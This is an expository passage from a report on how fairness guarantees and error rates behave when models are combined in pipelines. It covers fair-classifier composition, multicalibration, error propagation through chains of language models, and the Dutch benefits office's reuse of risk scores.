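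The problem is harder when the checks serve different purposes. Suppose ten equally qualified students win places at a university, but only two can pay the fees without help. The financial aid office considers it fair to offer each of the ten a full package with probability 0.5. The two who can pay will attend either way, while each of the other eight has only an even chance of attending. Anyone judging this system must first decide whether fairness applies to the offer of aid or to attendance.

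Group and individual measures of fairness can also give conflicting results for a combined system. Suppose half of group A has a chance of 1 at each college and the other half has 0.5, while everyone in group B has 0.75. Both groups average 75% for one application, but with two independent applications, the average chance of at least one acceptance is 87.5% for group A and 93.75% for group B. An equal opportunity test would show a new gap, even though the difference in chances has shrunk between any two people who started with different chances. A gap that appears only in the combined system is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't always mean that the combination treats similar people less alike.

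### When one stage chooses who reaches the next

In hiring, an employer usually chooses whom to interview and then whom to hire. Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, worked out when equal opportunity carries through such a process. For a qualified applicant,

Pr(hired) = Pr(interviewed) × Pr(hired | interviewed).

If qualified minority applicants have at least (1 + *ε*) times the majority's chance of an interview and, once interviewed, at least (1 + *δ*) times the majority's chance of a job, then their overall chance of getting a job is at least (1 + *ε*)(1 + *δ*) times the majority's. When *ε* and *δ* are both 0, each stage is fair and so is the whole pipeline.

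Bower and colleagues give an example in which 90 majority and 10 minority applicants compete for 20 interviews and 2 jobs. The same proportion of each group is qualified, and the employer picks only qualified people. If both stages treat the groups equally, an average of 0.2 minority applicants are hired. Tripling minority applicants' relative chance at either stage raises the average to 0.5, and cutting their relative chance to a third at the other stage returns the average to 0.2.

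This result is consistent with the example of the two checks because the two fairness tests cover different people. The income check passes 80% of all eligible applicants in both groups, but among those who passed the identity check, it passes everyone in group A and only 80% in group B. Bower and colleagues' condition applies to the people who reach the later stage, so testing the income check on them would reveal the problem.

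Their other condition is that the interview stage must be fair to people qualified for the job. This is harder to meet because recruiters may judge only whether someone has a good CV. Suppose 100 people in each group are qualified, but 80 in group A have a good CV and only 60 in group B do, perhaps because fewer had help writing one. The recruiter interviews 90% of those with good CVs in both groups, and the manager hires half of the qualified people interviewed. Each stage is fair by its own standard, yet 36 people in group A get a job and only 27 in group B do.

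Splitting cases between a model and a person can cause a similar problem. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) gives an example where a classifier and a human expert each satisfy equal opportunity, but the combined system does not when cases are divided between them to maximize accuracy. A classifier that is fair across all cases may not be fair on just the cases it decides.

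### Selecting a group, then scoring its members

The results for separate checks assume that one person's outcome doesn't depend on who else is being considered. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) drops this assumption. In its model, a company selects a team, and a manager later scores the members by comparing them with each other. The paper shows that unfairness in such a pipeline can be arbitrarily large even when there are only two stages and each is fair.

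A short proof shows that fair components can make an unfair system. Suppose a system divides equally qualified people into teams and selects one team at random, so that everyone has the same chance of selection. It then gives every member of one particular team a score of 1 and every member of the other teams a score of 0. The selection is fair, and so is the scoring within each team. But people on the other teams can never get a score of 1, although they are as qualified as the people who can.

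Ordinary bonus rules can produce a milder version of this effect. Dwork and colleagues compare two bonus rules for two teams of five. One rule divides a fixed pool of 100 within each team, giving more qualified members larger shares. The other pays all members of a team the same amount, which is larger if the team's average qualification is higher. Four of the ten people show the effect.

| | Team | Qualification | Share of fixed pool | Equal bonus |
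|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0.8 | 35 | 60 |
| Bob | 1 | 0.7 | 25 | 60 |
| Frank | 2 | 0.8 | 57 | 40 |
| George | 2 | 0.6 | 36 | 40 |

Alice and Frank are equally qualified, but Alice has strong teammates. She therefore gets less than Frank from the fixed pool but more from the equal bonus. George gets a larger share of the fixed pool than Bob despite being less qualified.

A company with good intentions could cause such gaps. If it places talented minority employees together for mutual support, they compete with each other for promotion, while talented majority employees stand out in weaker teams. A company that wanted to hold minority employees back could pair each of them with a slightly more qualified colleague. Dwork and colleagues show that simple audits, such as comparing teams' average quality or scores, can miss these problems. In the last example, minority and majority employees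 belong to the same teams, so the team averages for the two groups would look identical.

The grant office would create a similar risk if a model sorted letters into batches and each caseworker funded the three neediest applicants in a batch. An applicant's chances would then depend partly on which other letters the model put in the same batch.

### When a later step preserves fairness

Fairness does survive one common kind of hand-off. Suppose a model's chance *p* of flagging each applicant satisfies individual fairness, and the next stage receives only the flag. It reviews flagged applicants with probability *a* and the rest with probability *b*. An applicant's chance of review is then

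*b* + (*a* − *b*)*p*,

so the chances of two applicants differ by |*a* − *b*| × |*p*(*u*) − *p*(*v*)|. Because *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 1, this can't exceed the original difference, which was already within *D*(*u*, *v*). For example, if two applicants have flag chances of 0.1 and 0.2, and the office reviews 80% of flagged letters and 20% of the others, their chances of review are 0.26 and 0.32. The gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06.

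The argument extends to models with many possible outputs if individual fairness limits how much similar people's chances can differ for every set of outputs. Similar average scores are not enough, because a threshold of 0.5 completely separates an applicant who always scores 0.49 from one who always scores 0.51. Equal opportunity also carries over when the next stage uses only a yes-or-no label and serves the same purpose. But a score that gives equal pass rates at a threshold of 0.5 may give unequal ones at 0.8.

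The guarantee no longer holds when the next stage uses other information. Suppose two applicants, a renter and a homeowner, are alike for the purpose of detecting misstatements, and each has a 20% chance of being flagged. If the office reviews flagged letters only from renters, the renter has a 20% chance of review and the homeowner has none. Most of the pipelines described so far add other information in this way. A default model, for instance, combines a text score with income and debts, so a fair text score doesn't guarantee a fair result.

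Limited capacity can also break the guarantee, even if no one intends to use another feature. Dwork and Ilvento describe a bank that fairly sorts applicants into bins by their probability of repaying. Loan officers see only the bin, but their software lists applications alphabetically by surname. Because the bank has a limited number of loans, Adams and Alvarez are more likely to get one than Zhang and Zou.

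### Constructing fair combinations

Several of these problems have a known remedy. For tasks that compete for one slot, Dwork and Ilvento propose choosing a task at random, regardless of the person, and then running only that task's rule. If each advertiser is equally likely to be chosen, Ana and Beth would each see the job advertisement with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Neither advertiser has to change its rule or share data. However, the slot would stay empty more often. Beth's chance of seeing one of the two advertisements would fall from 80% to 55%.

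When an organisation has a fixed number of places, it can shuffle the applicants and apply a fair rule to each in turn until the places run out. If the number of applicants left equals the number of places left, it accepts them all. This would remove the advantage of Adams over Zhang, because shuffling makes everyone equally likely to be in each position. Dwork and Ilvento proved that no method can fill an exact number of places fairly if someone else controls the order in which applicants arrive and nobody knows how many will come.

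When selection is followed by scoring, the safest case is a scoring rule that does not depend on the rest of the team, because any individually fair selection then works. Dwork and colleagues also found selection methods that work when scores do depend on the team, provided that replacing one member with a similar person leads to a similar score. It is enough that, for any two people and any team missing one member, the person with the higher overall chance of selection is at least as likely to complete the team. Similar people then end up on similar teams, and their expected scores remain close.

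That guarantee assigns a score of 0 to people who were never selected, which can hide large differences among those who were. Suppose two similar applicants each have a 10% chance of being hired, but one would certainly be promoted and the other never would. Their overall chances of promotion differ by only 10 percentage points, but once they are hired the gap is 100 points. Dwork and colleagues give a separate selection method for the stricter standard, which requires similar people to have similar prospects once selected.

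Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues (2024), in *From Models to Systems*, take another approach for recommender systems, where one model retrieves candidate items and another scores them. They adjust the whole system at once and judge it by the benefit each group of users finally receives. This avoids having to prove that each stage is safe to combine, but someone must control all the stages.

### Scores meant for many users

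A company that sells a score to hundreds of customers can't adjust it to each customer's decision rule. It can still try to make the score reliable for all of them. A score is calibrated if it matches actual frequencies, so that about 40% of cases scored 0.4 have the trait. Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2017, requires this within every group in a large collection of possibly overlapping groups. For every score *s* and group *G*,

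average of *Y* among cases in *G* with score *s* ≈ *s*,

where *Y* is 1 for a case with the trait and 0 otherwise.

At the grant office, 44% of flagged letters contained a misstatement, with a rate of 49% in group A and 32% in group B. Giving every flagged letter a score of 0.44 would be calibrated overall but too low for group A and too high for group B. A multicalibrated score would be 0.49 in group A and 0.32 in group B. Any later user would then get the right rate for each group without knowing which group anyone belonged to.

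Multicalibration doesn't guarantee equal treatment. If the office reviewed every letter scoring above 0.40, it would examine all the flagged letters in group A and none in group B. It would therefore catch 90% of the misstatements in group A and none in group B. Multicalibration also covers only groups that the developer can identify from its data. Dwork and Ilvento point out that it would not protect parents if an employer's data did not record who has children.

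Decision calibration, introduced by Shengjia Zhao and colleagues in 2021, concerns the costs of acting on a prediction. For each decision-maker in a chosen class, the average cost they would calculate from the predictions must equal the average cost they actually incur:

average cost expected from the predictions = average actual cost.

Suppose a review costs the grant office £40 and a missed misstatement costs £100. With a score of 0.44, ignoring a flagged letter has an expected cost of £44, so the office reviews every flagged letter. The £44 is correct on average, so the office can rely on it for budgeting. But for the 280 flagged letters from group B, the true expected cost is £32, so reviewing them costs more than it saves.

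For a yes-or-no trait, ordinary calibration provides this guarantee. Decision calibration is more useful when a model divides its probability among many categories, such as the nine subjects DWP uses to sort letters. Checking full calibration would take enough cases to cover every combination of nine probabilities. Decision calibration requires checking only what affects the users' choices.

### How often fair parts combine badly

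The negative theorems prove that fair components *can* form an unfair system. Their proofs typically use rules that produce the worst result for some pair of people, and they don't estimate how often real rules behave this way. The theorems also assume that everyone agrees on *D*, and the results for "and" and "or" assume that the checks decide independently about each person. Real models often share training data, so their errors overlap. As the lending example shows, this overlap can widen or narrow a gap, depending on which groups it affects.

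Dwork and Ilvento ran a small simulation to see how often competing fair rules produce unfair results. They invented 100 students, each with a random suitability for a seminar and for a free pizza lunch held at the same time. Each event had an individually fair rule for invitations, and each student could receive at most one invitation. Depending on how the system settled conflicts, 14% to 42% of pairs of students had a larger gap in their chances for an affected event than *D* allowed. The average excess was between 0.03 and 0.07. This suggests that violations are common but usually modest, at least when the rules distinguish between people as sharply as fairness permits, as these did.

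Some evidence also comes from real data. Dwork and Ilvento cite a study by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker of an advertisement for science and technology careers that was meant to be gender-neutral. The ad reached men and women unevenly because other advertisers paid more to reach women. In Gradwohl and colleagues' experiments with Lending Club loans, adjusting each lender's model to satisfy equal opportunity often widened the gap between groups in who received at least one offer. This could happen if two lenders' biases had offset each other before their models were corrected separately.

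Nagireddy, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Function Composition in Trustworthy Machine Learning*, tested what happens when a developer applies several fairness corrections to one model. They ran nine combinations on seven datasets, on subjects including income, credit, mortgages and criminal reoffending. When the original model was very unfair and the initial correction helped only partly, one type of further correction improved the result each time. When the initial correction had already made the model almost fair, another type often overcorrected, disadvantaging the group previously favoured. No combination worked best in every case. These corrections all belonged to one development process, so the results are limited evidence about models from different organisations, but they are a reason to measure fairness again after each change.

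### Can a general-purpose model be fair?

A language model may screen CVs for one customer and summarise medical notes for another. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that no such model can satisfy the technical definitions of fairness across all its uses. Three of the paper's arguments are relevant to pipelines.

One argument is that developers can't make a language model unaware of sensitive traits, because text is full of clues to gender, origin and class, and removing them all would distort it. The argument is convincing for training data, but a particular pipeline may not need a model that knows nothing about gender. In the hospital triage test described earlier, removing name, age and gender from the patient's description almost stopped one model from changing the urgency level. This is only a partial answer, because short clinical descriptions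 are easier to strip of such clues than personal letters.

Anthis and colleagues also argue that different populations and uses place conflicting demands on a model. A lender should usually ignore gender, while a doctor may need to consider it. Even for one task, a model that is fair in one place may be unfair in another. Suppose a model approves 90% of creditworthy applicants with steady jobs and 60% of those without. In a town where half of the creditworthy applicants in each group have steady jobs, it approves 75% of the creditworthy applicants in both groups. In a town where 80% of those in group A and 20% of those in group B have steady jobs, it approves 84% and 66%.

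This is the strongest part of the case, and it applies equally to a conventional credit score. Language models make the problem larger because they have so many uses. But a lender in the first town could still show that its own pipeline satisfies equal opportunity. Anthis and colleagues accept this and call for evaluations specific to each context.

The remaining argument, based on Dwork and Ilvento's theorems, is that fairness does not compose. The theorems show only that fair components are not guaranteed to form a fair system. Some combinations are provably fair, and a designer can sometimes offset one component's unfairness with another's. The argument therefore can't establish that every pipeline built on a language model is unfair.

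Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their claims mathematically and that new definitions of fairness might avoid the difficulties. Their title, "The Impossibility of Fair LLMs", is therefore stronger than their argument. They do make a good case that no developer can certify a general-purpose model as fair for every pipeline its customers might build.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that language models might eventually follow an instruction to be fair in a given context, which would make the models' flexibility an advantage. Current evidence is mixed. They cite a study in which simply telling models to avoid harmful outputs greatly improved results on tests of bias. But in Wang and Song's hate-speech test, an explicit definition that covered sex did not close the gap for sentences about women.

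## How errors change as they pass through a chain of language models

The identity and income checks each gave a yes or a no, and a fixed rule combined the two. When one language model writes text for another, the second model can do more with a mistake than that rule could. It may repair the mistake, copy it or draw new conclusions from it.

A common estimate is that if each of *n* stages is right with probability *p*, the whole chain is right with probability *p*ⁿ. Five stages that are each 95% reliable give 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77, so almost a quarter of cases go wrong. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) follow the AI researcher Yann LeCun in stating the estimate's assumptions, which are that every stage has the same accuracy, errors are independent, and no stage corrects an earlier error.

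Suppose the grant office sends its 10,000 letters through five stages, and each stage handles 9,500 of them correctly. If errors at different stages are independent, about 7,740 letters get through without an error. If every stage fails on the same 500 letters, perhaps those with poor handwriting, 9,500 get through. If no letter fails at more than one stage, 7,500 get through. Evaluating each stage separately would give the same scores in all three cases.

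Correction can make a large difference too. Suppose each stage spoils 5% of the correct cases it receives but repairs half of the wrong ones. If a share *e* of cases is wrong before a stage, the share afterwards is 0.5*e* + 0.05(1 − *e*). Starting with no errors, 8.9% of cases are wrong after five stages, compared with 22.6% without repairs, and the share never exceeds 9.1% however long the chain gets.

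Errors can also lead to more errors. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total of numbers over many steps, then planted wrong totals in the record of earlier steps. The more wrong totals the record contained, the more often the models made a new mistake at step 100. Larger models had the same problem, but "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, did not. Each model read its own earlier answers, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about chains of different models.

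### What the next model doesn't receive

A stage's accuracy depends partly on the input it receives, but the *p*ⁿ estimate treats it as fixed. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence in *The Decomposition Tax* by splitting maths problems among several calls to the same model. Their main pipeline has four stages. The first lists the quantities and the question, a later one writes down the calculation, and the last gives the answer.

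In the strict version, each stage receives only the previous stage's output. In the full version, each stage also receives the original problem. The model, the stages, their instructions and the limit on output length are the same in both. The "decomposition tax" is the difference:

tax = accuracy of the full version − accuracy of the strict version.

The researchers tested 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 1 billion to 24 billion parameters. Each model attempted 200 problems from each of two benchmarks, GSM-Hard and MATH-500. The largest loss in the main tests was 40.5 percentage points, for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which solved 55.5% of the MATH-500 problems in the full version and 15.0% in the strict one. Of the 20 models compared in the four-stage pipeline, 17 clearly lost accuracy on MATH-500 and 16 on GSM-Hard.

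This can happen even when no stage makes a mistake, because a list of quantities can be accurate and still leave out something the next stage needs. Splitting the work was also a poor choice, since the same Gemma model solved 79.5% of the problems when it got each one whole in a single call.

Stages in the full version get longer prompts, which might help regardless of content. To test this, Bu and colleagues kept the original problem's layout but replaced all its words, or all but one, with blanks. This placebo contained at least 60% of the extra tokens (the word fragments that models process), but it recovered nothing on any of the three models. Even restoring half of the words recovered almost nothing. The test covered only GSM-Hard, and the researchers did not try letting the strict version use the same extra computation in another way.

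Much of the loss depended on a single instruction. In a three-stage pipeline, the researchers varied what one stage had to pass on and whether it wrote prose or a list. The table shows the loss in percentage points for Gemma 3 on MATH-500.

| What the stage passes on | Prose | List |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities, question and relationships between the quantities | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Quantities and question only | 11.5 | 36.5 |

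Telling the list-writing stage to include "every relationship stated between them" reduced the loss for all nine models on MATH-500 and three of four on GSM-Hard. At the grant office, the equivalent fault would be a list that contains "£600" and "Friday" but leaves out that the applicant must repay the £600 by Friday.

If only one stage can receive the original problem again, a later stage can be a better choice than an early one, even though everything later depends on the early one. Bu and colleagues compared the two in a pipeline where the first interface preserved the problem and the second condensed it. Gemma 3's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 23.5 points when the stage after the condensed message received the problem, but fell by 2.5 points when the stage before it did. The later stage was the better choice for all seven models on both benchmarks, likely because the earlier stage already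 had a good restatement and anything it gained still had to pass through the condensing step.

The researchers also tested a rule that a stage would lose accuracy if it had to write down a calculation immediately, but not if it could reason step by step. They fixed their predictions for two new pipelines before running them. Of the four predictions that could have distinguished this rule from a simpler one based only on the type of interface, three were wrong and the fourth was void. In one of the new pipelines, receiving the problem again helped Gemma 3 by 46 points at the stage that could reason and by only 9 at the stage that couldn't. Developers can't rely on this rule to find the weak point in a pipeline and have to measure each stage.

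Attaching the original doesn't guarantee that a model will use it properly. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Delegation Danger Band*, gave small models an outdated conclusion along with enough evidence to find the right answer. The stronger models mostly ignored the outdated conclusion when the prompt also included a corrected one. Without the correction, the four models followed the outdated conclusion 69% to 97% of the time.

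### How a wrong number becomes part of a story

Later stages can also rewrite an error until it is hard to recognise. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) studies this in a four-stage chain that produces a financial report. A "researcher" extracts figures from company filings, an "analyst" calculates changes and ratios, a "writer" turns these into prose, and a "reviewer" checks that the text is consistent. Only the researcher has access to the filings.

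In the paper's example, the researcher reports Boeing's costs as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate an 8.3% increase, the writer attributes the increase to supply chain disruptions, and the reviewer approves the result as sound.

Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong numbers in the researcher's output across 140 questions. To find the errors after each stage, they had GPT-4o look for suspicious claims without access to the sources, and they used a simple program to compare the numbers with reference values.

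| Text checked | Errors found by GPT-4o | Errors found by number matching |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's figures | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer's report | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewed report | 50.9% | 67.1% |

The largest fall came at the first interface, where figures became calculations. Part of the decline may be harmless, because GPT-4o can't flag a wrong number that is no longer there. In a similar pipeline without any checks, only 60.7% of the wrong numbers were still in the final report, because later stages had dropped or changed the rest. The fall from 72.0% to 50.9% therefore probably reflects both errors that became harder to find and errors that disappeared.

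A better model detects more errors but can't catch them all. At the first stage, the best model tested found 87.0% of the errors. Wrong percentages were often implausible, but wrong dollar amounts could easily look normal. Similarly, if a summary of a letter gives an applicant's rent as £540 instead of £450, only the letter would reveal the error.

Singh and Pawar also compared checks at different points, this time using Gemini 2.5 Flash for every stage. Each check was a program that matched numbers against reference values.

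| Checks | Wrong numbers remaining in the final report |
|---|---|
| None | 60.7% |
| One, at the end | 58.4% |
| One at each interface | 16.2% |

The paper concludes that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one, but its comparison doesn't establish this. The checks between stages could pass corrections to the next stage, while the check at the end could not change the report. Returning a faulty report for correction might have worked much better, but the study did not test that. The checks also relied on correct figures, which an office often won't have, though it could still compare the amounts in a summary with those in the letter.

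The results suggest that early checks find more errors. The first check caught 75.4% of the errors, the second 51.7% and the third 10.7%. If the checks missed errors independently, 10.6% of errors (0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893) would get past all three, but 23.1% did. The later checks caught almost nothing that the first had missed, so multiplying the failure rates underestimated how many errors would get through. Singh and Pawar point to reformatted numbers as a cause of missed errors, and an unusual format could get an error past all three checks.

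Catching an error also didn't always lead to a correct report. In 87 of 266 interventions, the wrong number disappeared but the next stage failed to insert the right one.

### When a later model changes the answer

Some pipelines use a second model, or a second call to the same one, to review an answer. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) describes such reviews with two parameters. The detection rate is how often a stage changes the answer it receives. The miscorrection rate is the share of the changed answers that are wrong.

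Five models answered maths and science questions. In some tests, three copies of a model debated for five rounds, and in others a single model reviewed its own answer. The detection rate in debates ranged from about 1% to 21%, depending on the model and the difficulty of the questions. The miscorrection rate was between 53% and 94% across both methods.

The high miscorrection rates don't mean that review usually lowers accuracy. Many changes replaced one wrong answer with another, so the number of correct answers stayed the same. Accuracy depends on the balance between the other two kinds of change:

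change in accuracy = share of answers going from wrong to right − share going from right to wrong.

In debates on hard competition maths, GPT-4.1 had a miscorrection rate of 84%, yet its accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%. Nilayam and colleagues think majority voting among the three copies may explain much of the gain. On easier problems, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters had a miscorrection rate of 94%, and its accuracy fell from 42% to 33%. In five of the eight main debate tests, accuracy changed by less than two percentage points.

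The paper also reports that under 2% of all changes were from right to wrong, which is hard to reconcile with one of its results. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its answers to graduate-level science questions, it changed 21.65% of them, and about a third of the new answers were right. That should have raised accuracy by 7.4 points, but accuracy fell by 2.0. Unless many revised answers were unreadable, about 9% of all answers must have gone from right to wrong.

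The 53% to 94% range applies mainly to outputs with many possible wrong values, such as amounts, dates and summaries. A yes-or-no flag has only one wrong value, so changing a wrong flag always corrects it. The main risk is that the reviewing model will change correct flags. The grant office's flag is wrong on 620 letters and right on 9,380. A reviewing model that corrected half of the wrong flags but changed 5% of the right ones would fix 310 errors and create 469, leaving 779 letters with the wrong flag.

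### When the last step affects the first

These chains all run in one direction, but real pipelines can contain loops. *Cascade Amplification in Administrative AI Pipelines* (April 2026) simulates a primary care pipeline with a loop. It models five AI tools, for scheduling, documentation, coding (assigning the codes that describe a visit), billing and referrals, with 1,000 artificial patients and 100 runs. The study's amplification factor is 1 if errors simply add up, lower if they partly cancel, and higher if the combination makes them worse.

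| Tools in the simulation | Amplification factor |
|---|---|
| Documentation and coding | 0.503 |
| All five, without feedback | 1.009 |
| All five, with referrals affecting scheduling | 2.245 |

A simple example shows why loops can have this effect. Suppose a wrong referral leads to an unnecessary appointment, which sometimes produces another wrong referral. If each error causes *r* further errors on average, and *r* is below 1, one original error grows to

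1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *r*).

The total is 2 errors if *r* is 0.5 and 10 if *r* is 0.9, so it depends heavily on the strength of the loop.

The simulation's inputs include a 2% rise in doctors' billed work, an eight-point shift towards higher-level visit codes, and a 28% error rate in triage. These come from published evidence, but none of them measures how strongly a wrong referral affects later scheduling. The factor of 2.245 is therefore a reason to look for loops in real clinics rather than an estimate of the harm they cause.

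Stored text can also bring an error back. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) planted errors in conversations with two 7-billion-parameter models. The errors faded from later replies but lasted longer in stored memory. A case file that a model reads and updates might preserve an error in the same way.

### Evidence from stronger models

Most of these experiments used small or older models. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models, including some of the best available in spring 2026. Each model had to edit a document and then reverse the edit, for example by splitting a set of accounts into separate files and merging them again. A perfect model would restore the original. Every edit was a separate call, so errors could pass from one call to the next only through the document.

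After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 had lost an average of 25% of the content. These results also provide a rough test of the *p*ⁿ approach. The middle column below shows how similar the final document would be to the original if every pair of edits preserved the same share as the first pair.

| Model | Similarity after 2 edits | Projected after 20 | Measured after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
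| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 41% | 48.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39% | 64.1% |

The projection is too pessimistic for all four models. It also puts the last two in the wrong order. They were almost equal after two edits but 16 points apart after 20, so a short test would not have revealed the difference.

About 80% of the loss came from rare failures that each lowered the score by at least 10 points. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62% of the 20-edit runs had no such failure, so an office that tried a similar pipeline on a few documents could easily see only good results. Document type also mattered. Seventeen of the 19 models handled Python code almost perfectly, but even the best model reached that standard in only 11 of the 52 fields tested.

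Models have improved quickly. GPT-4o scored 14.7% after 20 edits, while GPT 5.4, released 16 months after the version of GPT-4o tested, scored 71.5%. Today's best models probably score higher still.

A strong model at the end of a chain may not make up for a weak one earlier. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026), whose tests included newer models such as Claude Opus 5, found that a weaker model's summary often omitted warning signs that a stronger model would have noticed in the source. There was almost no loss when the summariser was as strong as the model reading the summary. An office that uses a cheap model to summarise letters and an expensive one to assess the summaries could therefore lose much of the benefit of the expensive one.

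### From maths problems to people's letters

Maths problems probably exaggerate the loss. Omitting one relationship can make a problem impossible to solve, whereas a letter may mention an eviction three times, so the fact can survive if one mention is dropped. On the one other task that Bu and colleagues could measure cleanly, the loss was smaller than on maths in all four comparisons. For example, one model lost 27.0 points on MATH-500 and 7.5 on the other task. However, the comparisons covered only two models, and the other task did not resemble a benefit claim.

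But some administrative interfaces are much narrower than those in the maths experiments. The grant office's scoring rule receives only a yes or a no, so an instruction to preserve relationships between facts could not help. The right comparison for an office is its own decisions, which may depend on one fact or on how several facts fit together.

Newer models also lose accuracy when they are chained. Gemma 4, a model with 12 billion parameters, solved 86.5% of MATH-500 problems in one call but lost 37.0 points in the strict pipeline. On average, the three newest models in that study lost about 11 points less than three older ones. Results from older models are still relevant because public bodies don't always use the latest ones. According to Open Rights Group, the Home Office's summary tool runs on GPT-4o, which scored 14.7% in the editing test. That score does not predict the tool's error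 rate, because summarising an interview once is very different from making 20 edits.

None of these experiments measured decisions about real people or compared losses between groups. If a summariser omits relationships more often when the writer uses a second language, group B would again bear more of the errors, even if the next model treated every summary alike. An office could look for this by running the same letters through its pipeline with and without the original attached at later stages, then counting how many decisions change in each group. It would need to know the right decisions only to tell which version was better.

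## Risk flags reused for other purposes in welfare and schools

A risk flag can stay in a file for years, whereas an error in a chain of language models can reach the last stage within minutes. People who had no part in creating the flag may act on it after everyone has forgotten the reason for it. The best-documented cases come from welfare offices and schools, and nearly all involve ordinary statistics or simple rules rather than language models.

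### How a flag turns into a fact

The full process has six steps, though few real cases include all of them:

1. A model, a rule or an official flags someone for a limited purpose, such as checking one tax return.
2. The organisation stores the flag without its date, its reason or any measure of uncertainty.
3. Another team or organisation finds the flag and reads it as a fact, for example that the person committed fraud.
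4. That team acts on it by refusing a request, visiting the person's home or checking their later applications more strictly.
5. The action creates new records, such as a refusal or an error found during a check.
6. Officials, or a model trained on the records, take these as confirmation that the flag was right.

The last two steps can make even a worthless flag look accurate. Suppose the grant office pays 10,000 people and gets the amount wrong for 500 of them. A flag marks 1,200 people at random, and the office checks only those.

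| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,200 | 8,800 |
| Wrong payments | 60 | 440 |
| Wrong payments on record | 60 | 0 |

The flag's sensitivity is 12%, but an analyst who trusts the records would estimate it at 100%, because every recorded error belongs to a flagged person.

The same records can also keep an accidental imbalance going. Suppose 5,000 of the recipients live in the north of the town and 5,000 in the south, and the error rate is the same in both areas, but by chance 900 of the flags fall in the north and 300 in the south. The office finds 45 errors in the north and 15 in the south. If it divides each year's checks in proportion to the previous year's results, the north keeps getting 900. If it sends every check to the area with more recorded errors, the north gets all 1,200 and the office learns nothing more about the south.

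Dividing the errors by the number of checks would show that both areas have an error rate of 5%. But this works only if all checks are equally strict. Suppose flagged people must produce every document, and the office records an error whenever one is missing. If 10% of correctly paid people can't find a document in time, the recorded error rate among flagged people rises to 14.5%, while a lighter check of everyone else would still give 5%. A fair test of the flag would need to put a random sample of unflagged people through the same strict check.

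### The Dutch benefits model

From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch benefits office, Toeslagen, then part of the tax authority, used a statistical model to choose applications for manual checks. The finance ministry's letter to Parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), explains how it worked. Every month the model gave each new or changed application for rent or childcare benefit a score from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.05. Officials checked as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had staff for, and the office held back the new benefit or the increase until they had finished. Some new applicants waited months for their money.

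Staff built the model from past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. They later added applications that the model had selected, which could have produced the feedback described above, but they also added some chosen at random.

The officials who did the checks saw neither the score nor the reason for the selection, so a high score could not influence them, but applicants were still exposed to mistakes in the check itself. The office could wrongly reduce a benefit if an applicant didn't send a document or the office misfiled it. Because the rules were strict, a small error could also lead to a large repayment demand. These demands were central to the childcare benefits scandal, which led the Dutch government to resign in 2021.

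According to *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, a government analysis, a risk classification model led officials to carry out about 92,000 checks on 79,000 people between 2014 and 2019. The people it selected differed greatly from benefit recipients as a whole.

| | Selected for a check | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| No Dutch nationality, rent benefit | 31% | 7% |
| No Dutch nationality, childcare benefit | 21% | 4% |
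| Has a partner, childcare benefit | 23% | 86% |
| Applicant's yearly income, childcare benefit | €14,948 | €38,485 |

The model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as a feature until October 2018 for childcare benefit and April 2019 for rent benefit. The Dutch data protection authority ruled that using nationality this way for childcare benefit was unlawful and discriminatory. In the model's defence, the ministry argued that it was meant to catch mistakes early and spare people large repayments, that officials made every decision, and that people on low incomes receive the largest benefits and so have the most to repay. The ministry accepted that it could not rule out bias.

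The ministry also reported that nationality gradually lost influence in the model as more correct applications from people without Dutch nationality entered the training data. If so, feeding the results of checks that found nothing wrong back into the model partly corrected an error.

More than two-thirds of the checks led to a lower benefit, and almost 6,000 led to a higher one. The model was therefore probably better than chance at finding errors. How much better is unclear, because some reductions came from missing documents and the ministry gave no comparable figure for randomly chosen applications.

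### New uses for an old score

Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2023) summarises an inquiry by the accountancy firm PwC into other uses of the scores. A screening team at the benefits office added the scores to reports of possible organised fraud. In one resulting case, officials investigated 41 people and stopped at least one benefit for 15 of them.

The office also used the scores to suggest addresses for joint inspections with other agencies. A score contributed to the choice of 107 addresses and was the only reason for choosing 56 of them. An inspection went ahead only if at least two agencies had picked the same address, which is a safeguard as long as the agencies have separate grounds for suspicion. Someone's benefit later changed at 11 of the 107 addresses. This figure can't be compared with the two-thirds for the original checks, because nobody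 knows how many of the 107 addresses inspectors visited.

The score was poorly suited to this use. It measured the risk of an error in one application, and according to the government analysis, an individual score means little without the scores of everyone else that month. The scores also went out of date, because the office stopped running the model in November 2019 but kept using the last set to select addresses until July 2020. Someone who had corrected their application in December could still have had November's score in June.

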